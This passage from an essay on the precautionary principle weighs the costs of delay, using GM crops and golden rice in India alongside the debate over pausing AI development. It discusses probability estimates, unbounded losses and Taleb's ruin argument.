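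Applying the rule requires a probability, and there may be no good estimate for a new technology. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median estimate of the chance of extinction or a similar disaster was 5%, and the average was 16.2%. If a precaution were justified only when the risk exceeded 10%, it would be justified using the average but not the median. In 1998 nobody could have credibly estimated the chance that GM food would cause an unforeseen illness.

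It also breaks down if the loss has no limit. As L grows, C/L shrinks towards zero, until any precaution against any imaginable catastrophe seems worth taking. Nassim Taleb and colleagues argued in 2014 that GM crops could ruin the world's ecosystems and that ordinary cost-benefit analysis cannot handle a risk of ruin. They have a point about repeated risks, since a 0.1% chance of ruin each year adds up to 63% over a thousand years (1 − 0.999^1000). But someone still has to show that the yearly chance is 0.1% rather than practically nothing. And if AI might kill everyone but might also prevent a pandemic that would, the possible loss is unlimited with or without a pause, so the decision depends on which of the two probabilities a pause would change more.

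Finally, the harm done by precaution may be as permanent as the damage it prevents. A government can lift a ban but cannot recall pollen that has spread, which is a good reason to lean towards waiting. But lifting a ban doesn't bring back children who died for lack of vitamin A, and it may not bring back the technology either. The German chemical company BASF moved the headquarters of its plant biotechnology business to the United States in 2012, eight years after approvals had resumed, because too few Europeans wanted its products.

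This loss is easier to see when counted in years of life instead of dollars. If India really lost 1.4 million years of life because golden rice was delayed, and the feared harm was 10 million years, the delay made sense only if that harm was more than 14% likely. If opponents caused a tenth of the delay, their part of it made sense only if the harm was more than 1.4% likely. People who oppose an AI pause make a similar argument about the medicines that AI might help to discover. A pause that exempted narrow systems for medical research would lose fewer years of life, so a smaller probability of disaster would justify it.
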